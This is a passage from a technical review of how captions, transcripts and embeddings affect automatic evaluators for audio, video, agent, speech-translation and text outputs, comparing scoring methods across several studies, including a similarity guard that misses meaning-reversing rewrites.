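For a direct rating, the model receives the clip and the request and writes a number on the scale that the human raters used. For a captioned rating, it first describes the clip in detail without the request. It then compares the description with the request and writes a number on the same scale, this time without the audio. The third method asks whether the clip contains the sounds in the request, but ignores the written answer. Instead it uses the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as its next word:

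$$\text{score}=\frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes})+p(\text{no})}$$

Kuan and colleagues also test CLAP, the audio counterpart of CLIP, which compares the clip with the request directly.

RELATE and PAM are collections of human ratings. Each pair in the last three columns consists of two clips made for the same request, one of which people preferred. The yes-probability and CLAP methods score each clip separately and pick the one with the higher score, while the other two methods prompt the model to choose between the clips.

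| Method | RELATE, Spearman's ρ | RELATE, Kendall's τ | PAM, Spearman's ρ | RELATE pairs correct | Baton pairs correct, two sounds | Baton pairs correct, three sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-probability | 0.556 | 0.396 | 0.589 | 77.6% | 71.0% | 67.8% |
| Captioned | 0.409 | 0.319 | 0.429 | 67.1% | 46.1% | 38.2% |
| Direct | 0.397 | 0.322 | 0.395 | 61.0% | 55.8% | 54.3% |
| Best CLAP version in each column | 0.432 | 0.291 | 0.477 | 76.0% | 69.0% | 61.9% |

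When the model wrote a rating, adding a caption barely changed the correlation on RELATE, which was 0.409 with the caption and 0.397 without. Replacing the written rating with the model's probability of answering "yes", while the model still received the audio, raised the correlation from 0.397 to 0.556. How an evaluator gets a score out of a model can therefore matter at least as much as whether there is a caption.

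Kuan and colleagues tested five audio models on both sets of ratings. The yes-probability beat the captioned rating in all ten comparisons, and the captioned rating beat the direct one in eight. Rewording the yes-or-no question did little harm. Across nine versions, the correlation for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on RELATE stayed between 0.516 and 0.565.

Kuan and colleagues did not compute a yes-probability from the captions, so nobody knows how much of the lead a captioned pipeline could recover with this better scoring method. It also requires access to a model's probabilities, which they did not have for the proprietary models. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore had to write its ratings, and reached a correlation of only 0.388 on RELATE.

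#### Ties and lost information

The order of the other three methods depends on the measure. CLAP beats both kinds of written rating on RELATE by Spearman's ρ but loses to both by Kendall's τ. This is probably because of ties, since a model that writes whole numbers gives many clips the same score, and the usual version of Kendall's coefficient corrects for this. The yes-probability leads by both measures, so its finer scale can't fully explain its advantage.

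Written verdicts can lose even more. Baton also includes single clips that people accepted or rejected, and Kuan and colleagues asked the models for the same two-way verdict. When a score has only two values, its AUC equals (1 + discrimination) ÷ 2. The direct verdicts had an AUC of 0.50 for all five models, which is a discrimination of zero. On requests with two sounds, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's captioned verdicts had an AUC of 0.59, a discrimination of 0.18, while its yes-probabilities had an AUC of 0.69. Such a gap can arise if a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 for a good clip and 0.70 for a bad one, because it writes "yes" for both.

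The captioned method clearly failed on the Baton pairs, but its scores of 46.1 and 38.2 percent, although below the 50 percent expected from guessing, do not establish that captions favour the wrong clip. One version of Audio Flamingo 3 got only 15.6 percent of the two-sound pairs right. The instructions forbid the judge to declare a tie, but two clips can easily produce nearly identical captions, and a model may then refuse to choose or answer in the wrong format. Kuan and colleagues do not report how they counted such answers. If they counted them as wrong, a judge that guessed on every pair and gave a usable answer 92 percent of the time would score 46 percent. Scores could also fall below half if the preferred clip usually came in the position that the judge chooses less often.

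#### Gist and fine distinctions

Kuan and colleagues also reversed the task, giving the model one clip and two captions and asking which caption fits better. In one set of pairs, people wrote both captions, but one caption described a different clip. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B chose correctly 97.3 percent of the time when it worked from its own description of the clip, the same as with the yes-probability and slightly better than the 95.1 percent for a direct choice. In another set, both captions were correct, but people preferred one. The model picked the preferred caption 48.6 percent of the time when it worked from a description, compared with 62.3 percent for a direct choice and 71.6 percent with the yes-probability. The descriptions kept enough detail to rule out a caption from a different clip, but not enough to choose reliably between two correct captions. The paper also tests another fine distinction,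 the order of events.

### Blind captions for claims about a film

*Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering* (Kumar, 2026) provides the clearest example of a scorer failing while the describer stays the same. The system under test answers questions about a film and attaches a time to each claim. A checker then decides whether the frame at that time supports the claim. Kumar wrote 12 questions about *Big Buck Bunny*, a ten-minute animated film. Five had ordinary factual answers, five rested on a false premise (such as asking the colour of a car in a film without cars), and two asked about the beginning or end. The system produced 40 claims, and Kumar tried three checkers.

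In the first test, a small vision-language model was given the frame and the claim and asked whether the image supported the claim. It approved all 40. In one case it confirmed that the car in the video was blue. Its reasons generally just repeated the claim.

The second checker used what Kumar calls blind captioning. The vision model described the frame without seeing the claim, and a language model with three billion parameters judged whether the description supported the claim. Under strict instructions, the judge rejected all 40 claims, including one that mentioned a squirrel where the caption had "squirrel character". It accepted all 40 when told to tolerate paraphrase. Its discrimination was zero in both cases, so blind captioning provided no benefit.

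For the third, Kumar kept the blind captions and replaced the judge with an entailment classifier, a small model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It flagged 11 of the 14 claims made in answer to false-premise questions and none of the 19 factual ones. Kumar checked the three unflagged claims by hand and found that they were true, because the system had not answered the question and had instead described something that was there. Seven of the 11 flagged claims were unsupported by the caption but did not contradict it, as expected, since a caption of a forest does not mention the absence of cars. The checker therefore has to fail any claim the caption does not support, as the strict scorer does in the cup-and-plate example.

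The perfect record on factual claims is weaker evidence than it appears, because the test could not expose errors that the vision model repeated. That model wrote the captions from which the system composed its claims, and it later described the frames for the checker. If it mistook a rabbit for a dog in the captions, it would probably do so again in the descriptions, and the classifier would approve the false claim.

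The evidence is also limited to one film and models small enough to run on a laptop, and some of the reported figures conflict. A table comparing the designs lists a flag rate of 0.12 for the language model judge, but the text reports only 100 percent and 0 percent. The same table lists 0.68 for the classifier, but the breakdown by question type gives 12 claims out of 40, or 30 percent. The 30 percent figure is safer because it matches the text and the separate count of entailment labels. Kumar also did not examine the probabilities the vision model assigned to "yes". A model that approves every claim may still assign lower probabilities to the false ones, as the audio experiments suggest.

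### Software agents on the web and on phones

The best-known comparison for software agents dates from 2024 and is now mainly of historical interest. Pan and colleagues checked automated verdicts on web tasks against WebArena's built-in tests, and verdicts on Android tasks against human judgments. The percentages show how often each evaluator agreed with those tests or judgments.

| Evaluator | Web tasks | Android tasks |
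|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, direct | 80.6 | 90.6 |
| Captioner and GPT-4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Captioner and Mixtral | 74.4 | 92.9 |
| Qwen-VL-chat, direct | 68.0 | 70.2 |

The captioned pipeline with GPT-4 and direct scoring with GPT-4V performed about equally well. The gap on the web was about 12 of 812 tasks, and the ranking reversed on Android. With the same captioner, GPT-4 as the judge was nearly 8 points better than Mixtral on the web but 3 points worse on Android.

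The largest gap is between Qwen-VL-chat as a direct judge and the pipeline that used a version of it as the captioner and Mixtral as the judge. The pipeline's gain can't be credited to the description step alone, because Pan and colleagues also trained the captioner further on screenshots and gave it the output of a separate program that reads text in images.

Agreement with the tests is a weak measure of an evaluator on the web tasks, because the agent succeeded only about 15 percent of the time. An evaluator that marked every attempt as a failure would have agreed about 85 percent of the time, more often than any of the four evaluators. The verdicts still carried some information, because Pan and colleagues used them to guide an agent's further attempts and raised its success rate by up to a relative 29 percent.

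*AutoEval* (Sun, Hua and Xia, 2025) develops the captioned design further for phones. A language model first lists the screen states that a task must pass through, such as an open search page with certain words in the search field. A vision-language model then describes each screenshot, and a second language model compares the description with the remaining states and marks each as a success or as uncertain. A final step rejects inconsistent verdicts, such as one that credits the words in the search field but not the page containing the field. The judging system agreed with human evaluation 94.35 percent of the time.

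This design makes omissions less harmful because when a description leaves something out, the state stays uncertain and a later screenshot can still confirm it. Details that appear on screen only briefly can't be recovered this way. Invented details are more dangerous because the last step checks only whether the verdicts are consistent with each other, and a false description can easily pass that check. Errors can also occur before anything is described. When Sun and colleagues compared automatic lists of states with lists made by people, the automatic lists covered about 93 percent of the human entries.

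### When a description step helps

A description step is most useful when the model that would otherwise judge directly makes poor use of the original. That model may agree with claims too readily, as Kumar's vision model did, or interpret sound less well than the captioner, as most of the open models that Lu and colleagues tested on MMAR did. A description also allows the use of scorers that accept only text, such as the entailment classifier. The benefit in the first two cases should shrink as direct judges improve, and Gemini 2.5 Pro already did slightly better with the audio than with its own captions.

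The description step does the most harm when a verdict depends on details that captions tend to omit, as when judging spatial relations, scenes for robots or two nearly equal candidates. For these cases, a capable judge that sees the output directly is the better starting point, preferably one that gives a probability and not just a verdict. Longer captions help up to a few hundred words, but *CaptionQA* found almost no benefit beyond that.

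When a captioned pipeline performs badly, it is worth changing the scorer before blaming the captions. Kumar made a useless checker work without changing the describer, and Kuan and colleagues gained more from changing the scoring method than from adding or removing a caption. Neither tested every scorer both with and without descriptions. A developer with a few hundred labelled outputs could run that comparison to separate the effect of the scorer from the effect of the descriptions, for the faults that matter in their application.

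## Experiments on transcripts in speech evaluation

When a system produces speech, the usual description is a speech recogniser's transcript. The scorer may be BLEU, a language model judge, or a learned metric, which is a model trained to predict human ratings of translations. Because a person can write out what the recording contains, evaluators can count the recogniser's mistakes directly. The standard measure is the word error rate:

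$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

Here S is the number of words the recogniser replaced, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the correct transcript. Every word counts equally, so losing "not" raises the error rate no more than losing "the".

BLEU takes the share of the transcript's single words that also appear in the reference translation. It does the same for sequences of two, three and four words, and combines the four shares with a penalty B for transcripts that are too short:

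$$\text{BLEU}=100\times B\times(p_1p_2p_3p_4)^{1/4}$$

One misrecognised word can affect as many as four of the four-word sequences that BLEU compares. One such error in the middle of an otherwise perfect 20-word sentence produces a word error rate of 5 percent but lowers BLEU from 100 to about 86.

### Recognisers that repair the speech

The recogniser that transcribed "Guillermo" as "of the ermo" made a good translation look bad. Recognisers can also hide errors in speech, because they choose words partly by how likely the sequence is in the language. If a system mispronounces "water" as "waiter" after "a glass of", the recogniser may well transcribe it as "water".

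Salesky, Mäder and Klinger (2021), in *Assessing Evaluation Metrics for Speech-to-Speech Translation*, found that the speech recogniser repaired errors in synthesised speech when transcribing it. It restored mispronounced words and in some cases changed the word order. They give selected examples but no count, so the frequency of these repairs is unknown. Even so, the repairs undermine Jia and colleagues' assumption that transcript-based BLEU is a lower bound on quality, because that assumption holds only if the recogniser's errors always lower the score.

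A speech recogniser with a low word error rate can still hide a speaker's mistakes. Testers usually measure the rate on recordings of correct speech, where relying on context makes the transcript more accurate. In faulty speech, the same reliance on context hides mistakes, so a recogniser with a lower error rate may hide more of them.

Transcripts also omit the sound of the voice. Salesky and colleagues compared two speech synthesisers whose human ratings for naturalness did not overlap. None of the transcript-based scores distinguished the two.

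### Swiss German and the problem of spelling

The main experiment by Salesky and colleagues shows that a recogniser can badly distort a score even when it gets the meaning of the speech right. They translated text into German and two Swiss German dialects, synthesised speech from the translations, and transcribed it with a commercial recogniser that supports Swiss German.

| Measure | German | Bern dialect | Zürich dialect |
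|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU of the translated text, before synthesis | 45.3 | 40.2 | 44.5 |
| BLEU of the transcript | 41.5 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| Character-level BLEU of the transcript | 78.1 | 46.5 | 55.8 |
| Human rating of the speech, from 1 to 5 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 3.3 |

The text translations were of similar quality, and people rated the dialect speech only about half a point lower than the German. BLEU dropped from over 40 to under 4, which is far out of proportion to that half-point difference, though the ratings cover just 20 sentences per language.

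Much of the drop comes from spelling. Swiss German has no standard spelling, so the German word "Scheintüren" (false doors) can appear as "Schiitüre", "Schiintüürä" or "Schiporte". The recogniser follows one convention and the reference another, so BLEU counts correctly spoken words as wrong. Character-level BLEU gives partial credit for similar spellings, so it falls less.

The recogniser's spelling also made the two dialects look more alike. BLEU between the Bern and Zürich reference texts was 12.7, but 23.6 between the transcripts. Unlike the repairs to pronunciation, this standardisation lowers scores against the references, but both remove real differences. The transcripts therefore give an evaluator less evidence than the recordings about whether a system spoke the right dialect.

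Salesky and colleagues converted both transcripts and references to a phonetic form. Scores for the dialects rose by 10 to 20 percent, but the gap with German remained, and the conversion added another model to the evaluation.

### Text-free metrics in 2022

Two papers from 2022 report experiments without a speech recogniser. Their models are now old, but the comparisons still help to separate errors caused by transcription from those caused by a poor scorer.

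Besacier, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *A Textless Metric for Speech-to-Speech Comparison*, trained a model on 990,000 pairs of recordings to predict each pair's BLEU score from the sound alone. A speech encoder converts each recording into a sequence of sound units, and a second network compares the sequences. The model's predictions had a Pearson correlation of 0.976 with BLEU computed from the correct texts. For BLEU computed from automatic transcripts, the correlation was 0.805 when the speech recogniser had a word error rate of 10.1 percent and 0.593 when the rate was 28.8 percent.

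The comparison favours the new metric. Its training and test pairs came from the same collection, where most scores were either low or close to the maximum, which made the scores easier to predict. The recogniser also had to transcribe both recordings, although an evaluator often has the reference as text. More importantly, the target was BLEU rather than human judgment, so even a metric that matched BLEU perfectly would reproduce its faults.

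In *BLASER*, Chen, Duquenne and colleagues (2022) collected more than 40,000 human ratings across seven translation directions. The BLASER metric converts the source speech, the translated speech and a spoken reference into vectors. Its simpler version averages the translation's cosine similarity to the source and to the reference. The other version uses a small network trained on human ratings. The table shows each version's correlation with human ratings of individual sentences, averaged over the seven directions.

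| Metric | Input | Trained on human ratings | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Transcript | No | 0.31 |
| BLASER, cosine version | Speech | No | 0.49 |
| COMET, a learned metric | Transcript | Yes | 0.52 |
| COMET, retrained with the new ratings added | Transcript | Yes | 0.53 |
| BLASER, trained version | Speech | Yes | 0.58 |

Replacing BLEU with COMET while keeping the transcript raised the correlation by 0.21. Removing the transcript raised it much less. When Chen and colleagues trained BLASER with speech for the source and text for the reference, the correlation was 0.568 with speech for the translation and 0.539 with text. As in the experiments on sound clips, the choice of scorer mattered more than the description step.

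BLEU could disagree sharply with human ratings even when the transcript was accurate. In two examples where the text matched the audio, a German translation that people rated 4.5 out of 5 had a BLEU score of 4.0, while one they rated 2.5 had a score of 78.6.

### How accurate a transcript needs to be

A threshold of 20 percent word error rate comes from a related use of transcripts, the evaluation of systems that translate speech into text. Cettolo, Gaido and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics*. The output of these systems needs no transcription, but the best learned metrics also take the source as text, and the source is a recording. Without a human transcript, an evaluator can either run a speech recogniser on the recording or translate the reference translation back into the source language.

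Cettolo and colleagues used MetricX, a learned metric, to test whether automatic transcripts or back-translations gave scores closer to those based on human transcripts, which they treated as the standard. Automatic transcripts gave closer scores in 87.4 percent of 1,472 comparisons when their word error rate was at most 20 percent. Above that rate, back-translations gave closer scores in 85.5 percent of 200 comparisons.

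Of those 200 comparisons, 182 came from European Parliament recordings, and transcripts won all 18 that came from TED talks. A second test is more convincing because it used automatically segmented audio, as an evaluator often must. Above 20 percent, back-translations won 83 percent of the comparisons on the talks and 86.5 percent on the parliamentary recordings.

The threshold marks the point where the better substitute changes between a transcript and a back-translated reference, so it doesn't show when transcripts are accurate enough. It doesn't apply to generated speech, where the transcript is the scorer's only evidence about the output and a back-translated reference provides none. The Swiss German results also show that spelling conventions can matter more than the number of recognition errors.

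The effect of recognition errors depends on how much the scorer uses the transcript. On the talks, Cettolo and colleagues gave COMET source sentences unrelated to the translations, and its scores still correlated at 0.98 with the standard ones, so it was clearly relying on the reference translation. MetricX's correlation fell to 0.58 in the same test, compared with 0.97 when it had transcripts from the recogniser Whisper. A scorer that barely uses the source text will seem robust to transcript errors, but it will also gain little from more accurate transcripts.

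Another error favours the system under test when the evaluation uses the same speech recogniser. If the recogniser turns "ship" into "sheep" and the system translates "sheep", a scorer given the same transcript won't detect the mistake. Cettolo and colleagues suspect that this inflates scores. In their tests on a system built around Whisper, Whisper's transcripts agreed less well with the standard than those of a less accurate recogniser (0.947 against 0.953). More accurate transcripts should have agreed better, but the gap is small and agreement alone doesn't prove inflation.

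### Meaning that the words leave out

The correct translation of a sentence can depend on how a person says it. A pause can determine which of two meanings a sentence has, and French, Spanish and Italian often mark the speaker's gender where English does not. Züfle, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation*, tested whether automatic metrics detect such cues. Each test pair contains a correct and an incorrect translation of the same recording, and a metric succeeds if it scores the correct one higher. One set has 1,612 pairs that differ in gender agreement, and the other has 15,972 pairs in which the correct translation depends on stress, intonation, pauses, emotion or politeness.

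A metric that receives only a transcript can't detect these cues, however low the transcript's word error rate. COMETKiwi, a version of COMET that needs no reference, scored exactly 50 percent on the second set. It scored 55 to 62 percent on gender, perhaps because it gives higher scores to the forms of one gender or because some sentences contain hints.

Access to the recording did not solve the problem. BLASER 2.0, a successor to the 2022 metric, chose correctly in 51 to 52 percent of pairs. SpeechQE, which combines a speech encoder with a language model, chose correctly in 20 to 38 percent, with ties counted as failures. The general audio model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was also correct less than half the time because it gave both items in most pairs the same score, and specific instructions to pay attention to the voice did not consistently improve its results.

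Züfle and colleagues then looked for where the cues disappear. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to recover features such as the speaker's gender from the numbers inside each model. The probes worked well on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and on a new metric built with Whisper's encoder, so both contained the information but did not use it. On another new metric, built with the SONAR encoder, the probes did little better than always guessing the most common answer. SONAR is trained to represent sentences with the same meaning similarly, which probably removes differences in voice.

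Züfle and colleagues also replaced each recording with an unrelated one. The Whisper-based metric's rank correlation with human ratings (Kendall's τ) fell only from 0.178 to 0.154, so it made little use of the recording. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's correlation fell from 0.320 to 0.039, so it did use the recording, but apparently for the words rather than the voice. They attribute part of the problem to the training data, in which few ratings depend on how something was said.

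Transcripts worked well for evaluating ordinary translation quality. COMETKiwi's correlation was 0.346 with human transcripts and 0.286 with Whisper's, which had a word error rate of 24.4 percent. SpeechQE and BLASER 2.0 reached 0.298 and 0.244 from the recordings. The comparison is cleaner within a single model. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's correlation was 0.404 with human transcripts, 0.349 with Whisper's and 0.320 with the recordings. Whisper's transcripts were therefore slightly more useful to it than the recordings, even though their word error rate was well above the 20 percent threshold.

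### Judges of spoken answers

In research on voice assistants, the transcript describes the output under evaluation. In *SageLM*, Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had judges compare two spoken answers to a written question for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. A judge's verdict scored 1 if it matched the human-checked verdict, 0 if it was the opposite and 0.5 if only one of the two was a tie. A judge that called every pair a tie would therefore score at least 50 percent.

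| Judge | Input | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| SageLM | Speech | 82.8% |
| GPT-4o | Whisper transcript | 75.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Speech | 56.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Whisper transcript | 48.6% |

SageLM is Qwen2.5-Omni-7B trained on more than 300,000 examples of this task, so its lead over GPT-4o combines the effects of audio input and that training. Without the training, the same model did far worse than GPT-4o given transcripts.

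The two Qwen2.5-Omni-7B rows differ only in input, and the model scored 8 points higher with speech than with transcripts, the reverse of the result from Züfle and colleagues. Ge and colleagues attribute the poor transcript result to the model's small size and weak instruction following, but the same model judged speech, so size alone does not explain the difference. Both scores are also close to what a judge would get by always answering "tie", so this is weak evidence for either kind of input.

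The test favoured transcripts in one respect, because Ge and colleagues built it from synthesised speech and discarded clips that Whisper transcribed badly. When they switched to real answers from two voice assistants, Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni, GPT-4o's agreement fell to 69.3 percent while SageLM's rose to 88.0 percent.

One example suggests that transcription errors caused some of GPT-4o's misjudgements. Kimi-Audio used a hoarse voice to answer a question about stress, and Whisper garbled the advice, producing phrases such as "Get moving for many times". GPT-4o then preferred the other assistant's answer, but SageLM and the human judges did not. Unequal error rates can reverse a ranking in this way, because the content looks worse when the recogniser handles the voice poorly. Ge and colleagues don't report how many of GPT-4o's errors had this cause.

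A judge can't assess tone from a plain transcript, so Ge and colleagues tested only speech judges on emotion, gender and cartoon voices. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was right in 28 to 43 percent of cases before training, while SageLM was right in 83 to 99 percent. Only 4,270 of SageLM's training examples concerned these acoustic features. This supports the view that speech judges lack suitable training data. However, the test used the same kind of synthesised voices as the training, and the contrasts were clear, such as happy against sad.

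### Transcripts with sounds written in

Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) found what looks like the opposite result in *MTalk-Bench*, where model judges did far better on tone and background sound when they had text. The study evaluated conversations with ten speech systems, along with human responses. People judged the recordings, and three audio-capable models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged either the recordings or transcripts. On non-verbal cues, the models' correlation with human judgments dropped to nearly zero with recordings but was often above 0.85 with transcripts.

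The difference lies in what the transcripts contained. For MTalk-Bench, Du and colleagues added labels for tone and background sounds, such as "[laughs]", to the recogniser's output, so the judge did not have to detect a laugh and only had to decide whether it suited the conversation. Züfle and colleagues gave their text-based metrics only words, which left out the deciding cue.

The high correlation therefore shows only that judges can assess a non-verbal cue once it has been put into words, not that a recogniser's transcript preserves tone or that an automatic pipeline would do as well. Such a pipeline would need a describer that reliably detects laughs, sighs and alarms, because by the product rule the describer's errors would limit the whole chain.

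The choice of labels also limits which differences the scoring model can detect. The label "[laughs]" doesn't distinguish a friendly laugh from a mocking one, so two answers with opposite effects on a listener can have the same transcript. Before relying on labelled transcripts, an evaluator should check that the labels cover the distinctions the verdict depends on, and measure how often the describer gets them right.

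## Tests with planted errors

Even a complete and accurate description is of little use if the detail that matters doesn't affect the score. To test for this, evaluators can plant an error by changing one fact in a correct description, then check whether the score changes. In the cup-and-plate example, "a red cup to the left of a blue plate" becomes "a red cup to the right of a blue plate". The describer isn't involved in this test, so if the score stays the same, the fault is in the scorer. The test also needs a control that changes the wording but not the meaning, such as "a blue plate with a red cup on its left". Without it, a scorer that reacts to every edit would appear to be detecting factual errors.

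Tests with planted errors don't measure how often a blind spot causes wrong verdicts in use. Suppose a scorer misses half of all reversed positions. If a generator reverses positions in one image out of 100 and the captions report this correctly, the blind spot causes wrong verdicts on 0.5 percent of images. If the generator reverses them in one image out of five, it causes wrong verdicts on 10 percent. If the captions never mention positions, the blind spot doesn't affect the verdicts.

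### Embedding similarity and reversed meaning

In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited a guard in a working agent system. The guard compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if the cosine similarity of their embeddings falls below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it raised no alarms. One rewrite turned "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" into an instruction to administer the drug, and its similarity to the original was 0.96.

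The guard also approved the 15 faithful rewrites. Since it approved everything, its discrimination was zero. A better threshold would barely have helped, because the harmful rewrites scored between 0.83 and 1.00 and the faithful ones between 0.87 and 0.99. Even a threshold chosen using the correct labels gave a discrimination of at most 0.16. The guard did worse on rewrites that changed a quantity or weakened "must" to "should" than on simple negations. In one of the two test sets, every weakened instruction scored higher than every faithful rewrite.

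This happens because people usually reverse a statement by changing a word or two, but restate it by replacing most of the words. Frias measured this with the Jaccard index, the number of distinct words that two texts share divided by the total number of distinct words across both. It averaged about 0.72 between an instruction and its reversal, and 0.06 between an instruction and a full restatement. Cosine similarity followed the wording. Frias compared close reversals with distant restatements, using nine embedding set-ups on each of two tasks. The AUC was zero in 13 of the 18 combinations and never above 0.04.

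The choice of test pairs largely explains the AUC of zero, which would otherwise suggest that the embeddings get meaning backwards. Frias also built a set in which word overlap was the same for matching and opposite meanings, and the AUC there ranged from 0.44 to 0.82. The two best embedding models reached 0.79 to 0.90 at telling complete reversals from paraphrases with equal overlap. The better models' scores therefore do reflect reversals, but wording affects the scores more. No single threshold works well, because the best one shifted by a median of 0.26 between pairs with high and low overlap.

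The test by Frias that most resembles an evaluation pipeline examines the answer grader in LlamaIndex, a software library for building language model applications. By default, the grader accepts an answer if the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of a reference answer is at least 0.8. It accepted between 42.5 and 85 percent of wrong answers, depending on the embedding set-up, and its discrimination never exceeded 0.175.

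The balanced set has only ten pairs per condition, and a single annotator labelled them, so the exact figures are uncertain. The evidence that the guard failed is stronger, since none of the 56 harmful rewrites came near its threshold.

#### Why topic outweighs negation

Earlier work on negation helps explain these results. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) gave eight embedding models a sentence and two candidates, a close paraphrase and the same sentence with a simple negation. On average, the models rated the paraphrase as more similar 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A harder test combined negations with antonyms and offered three candidates. The models averaged 59 percent on it, compared with 33 percent for guessing, although one larger model reached 82 percent.

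Cao also compared negated pairs with pairs whose similarity people had rated. The models scored a sentence's negation as about as similar to it as a sentence people had judged roughly equivalent, with the negation scoring higher in about 52 percent of cases.

Cosine similarity adds up contributions from every entry in the two vectors, so a change confined to a few entries has little effect. In a simplified case, two identical vectors each have 100 entries of equal size. If reversing a description's meaning flips the sign of only two entries in one vector, the cosine falls from 1 to 0.96. Most entries probably reflect subject matter, because the main benchmarks for embedding models emphasise search, classification and clustering. A search for whether a drug is safe, for example, should return pages that call it unsafe.

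Cao's proposed repair supports this explanation. It leaves the embedding model unchanged but gives more weight to the vector entries that best separate paraphrases from negations. With 200 training examples, average accuracy on the harder test rose from 59 to 74 percent. The vectors therefore already contained much of the missing information, but ordinary cosine similarity gave it too little weight.

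Repairs may not work on new text, however. Frias adjusted the guard's decision rule for word overlap, and its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 0.75 on one set of texts but only 0.53 on a set written separately. An entailment classifier, the kind of scorer that fixed Kumar's film checker, had an AUC of 0.83 on the first set and 0.53 on the second. Anyone who copies Kumar's design should test it on text that wasn't used to develop it.

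### The order of sounds

Embeddings used to compare a recording directly with text have a similar weakness. The CompA benchmark contains sets of sound clips and captions that combine the same elements differently. CompA-Order changes the order of the sounds, as in "a dog barks before a car engine starts" and the reverse. CompA-Attribute changes who does what, such as whether a woman or a baby is laughing. A model must choose the right caption for a clip and the right clip for a caption, and the combined score counts only cases where it does both.

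Kuan and colleagues used CompA to compare their yes-probability method with CLAP. CLAP scores a clip by the cosine similarity between the clip's embedding and the caption's. Their method also agreed better with human ratings than CLAP did. CompA-CLAP is a version of CLAP with extra training on the kind of distinction CompA tests. The table gives the percentage of cases each method got right.

| Method | Order, choosing the caption | Order, choosing the clip | Order, combined | Attribute, combined |
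|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-probability, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 67.0 | 52.0 | 45.75 | 24.9 |
| CompA-CLAP | 40.7 | 35.6 | 33.85 | 15.1 |
| Best general-purpose CLAP version in each column | 21.5 | 9.3 | 4.5 | 11.2 |

The general-purpose models did worse than guessing. Random scores would get everything right about 17 percent of the time in a case with two clips and two captions. A model can do worse than that without favoring the wrong order. If its score doesn't depend on order, one caption will still score slightly higher for both clips, perhaps because of its phrasing, so the score will always be wrong for one of the clips.

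Extra training raised the combined order score from 4.5 to about 34 percent, so this weakness is not inherent in comparing vectors. The best question-based score was still below 50 percent. The yes-probability method and CompA-CLAP had lower combined scores on attributes than on order, while the general-purpose models scored higher on attributes. The comparison does not include a captioned pipeline.

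### Small changes in documents

Language model judges react to negation. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) altered one sentence in each Wikipedia passage by inserting "not", swapping "and" with "or", or replacing a name. Seven models rated the similarity of the original and altered passages from 0 to 100. All seven lowered the score most for a negation, less for a changed name and least for a swapped conjunction.

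The judges differed greatly in how far their scores fell. For a single sentence and its negation, the average rating ranged from 18 for GPT-4o and Gemma 4 to 52 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In passages of 15 to 19 sentences with one negated sentence, GPT-5.6 Sol rated 99 percent of pairs at 90 or higher, while GPT-4o rated 16 percent that high. With a pass mark of 90, GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore miss nearly every planted negation, while GPT-4o would catch most of them.

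The judges rated overall similarity, and nearly all the sentences matched, so the high ratings are not necessarily mistakes. But they show that a single false statement can have little effect on the overall rating of a long text. A scorer that rates the overall match between a request and a 300-word caption could miss an error in the same way. Asking about each requirement separately should reduce this risk.

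Judges usually gave higher ratings when the altered sentence stood among sentences from an unrelated article than among related ones. The average rating was higher in 19 of 21 combinations of judge and change, by up to 9.7 points. Aksoy and colleagues suggest that related sentences can contradict the altered one, making the change seem more serious. A caption usually mentions an object's position only once, so the surrounding text is unlikely to contradict a false one. GPT-4o and Gemma 4 also penalised changes in the first half of a passage more than changes in the second half, by up to 5 or 6 points.

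The judge's prompt affected how heavily it penalized errors. When Aksoy and colleagues removed the descriptions of score ranges from Gemma 4's prompt, its average rating for negated passages rose from 81 to 91. With a different rubric, which reserved top marks for complete equivalence, the average was 64. Under this rubric, Gemma 4 still put 75 percent of the passages with a swapped "and" or "or" in the top band. Every planted negation contained the word "not", so the experiment can't show whether the judges understood the reversed claim or just treated "not" as an important edit.

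#### A control with no error

One variation works much like a describe-then-score pipeline. Gemma 4 turned each passage into a list of facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, and a program calculated the overlap between the two lists. Altered passages averaged between 47 and 51, which looks like a large effect for a single changed sentence.

A control showed that it was mostly noise. When Aksoy and colleagues compared passages with themselves, the average score was only 58, because Gemma 4 often worded the same fact differently on each reading. It once called the subject "the half-built sloop" on the first reading and "Stork", the ship's name, on the second, and the program counted these as different facts. Altered passages scored higher than identical ones of the same length 37 to 41 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if the alterations had no effect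 on the score. Under the other three prompts, identical passages scored 100 in more than 99 percent of cases. This control takes little effort and detects a describer whose output varies too much for exact comparison.

### Which errors people consider serious

A scorer can detect every planted error and still rate the errors' severity differently from people. For *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed one character in Chinese descriptions of eight photographs so that a person's gender, age, type of clothing or clothing colour was wrong. Twenty-five students and four language models rated the faulty descriptions from 0 to 100, comparing them with the photographs in one condition and with correct descriptions in the other.

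The table gives the average ratings implied by the study's statistical model. GPT-4o, the judge, is now an old model, but the comparison shows what can change when text replaces an image.

| Planted error | People, with photograph | GPT-4o, with photograph | People, with correct text | GPT-4o, with correct text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 25 | 37 | 26 | 70 |
| Clothing colour | 33 | 48 | 38 | 79 |
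| Age | 53 | 46 | 51 | 78 |
| Clothing type | 53 | 59 | 59 | 87 |

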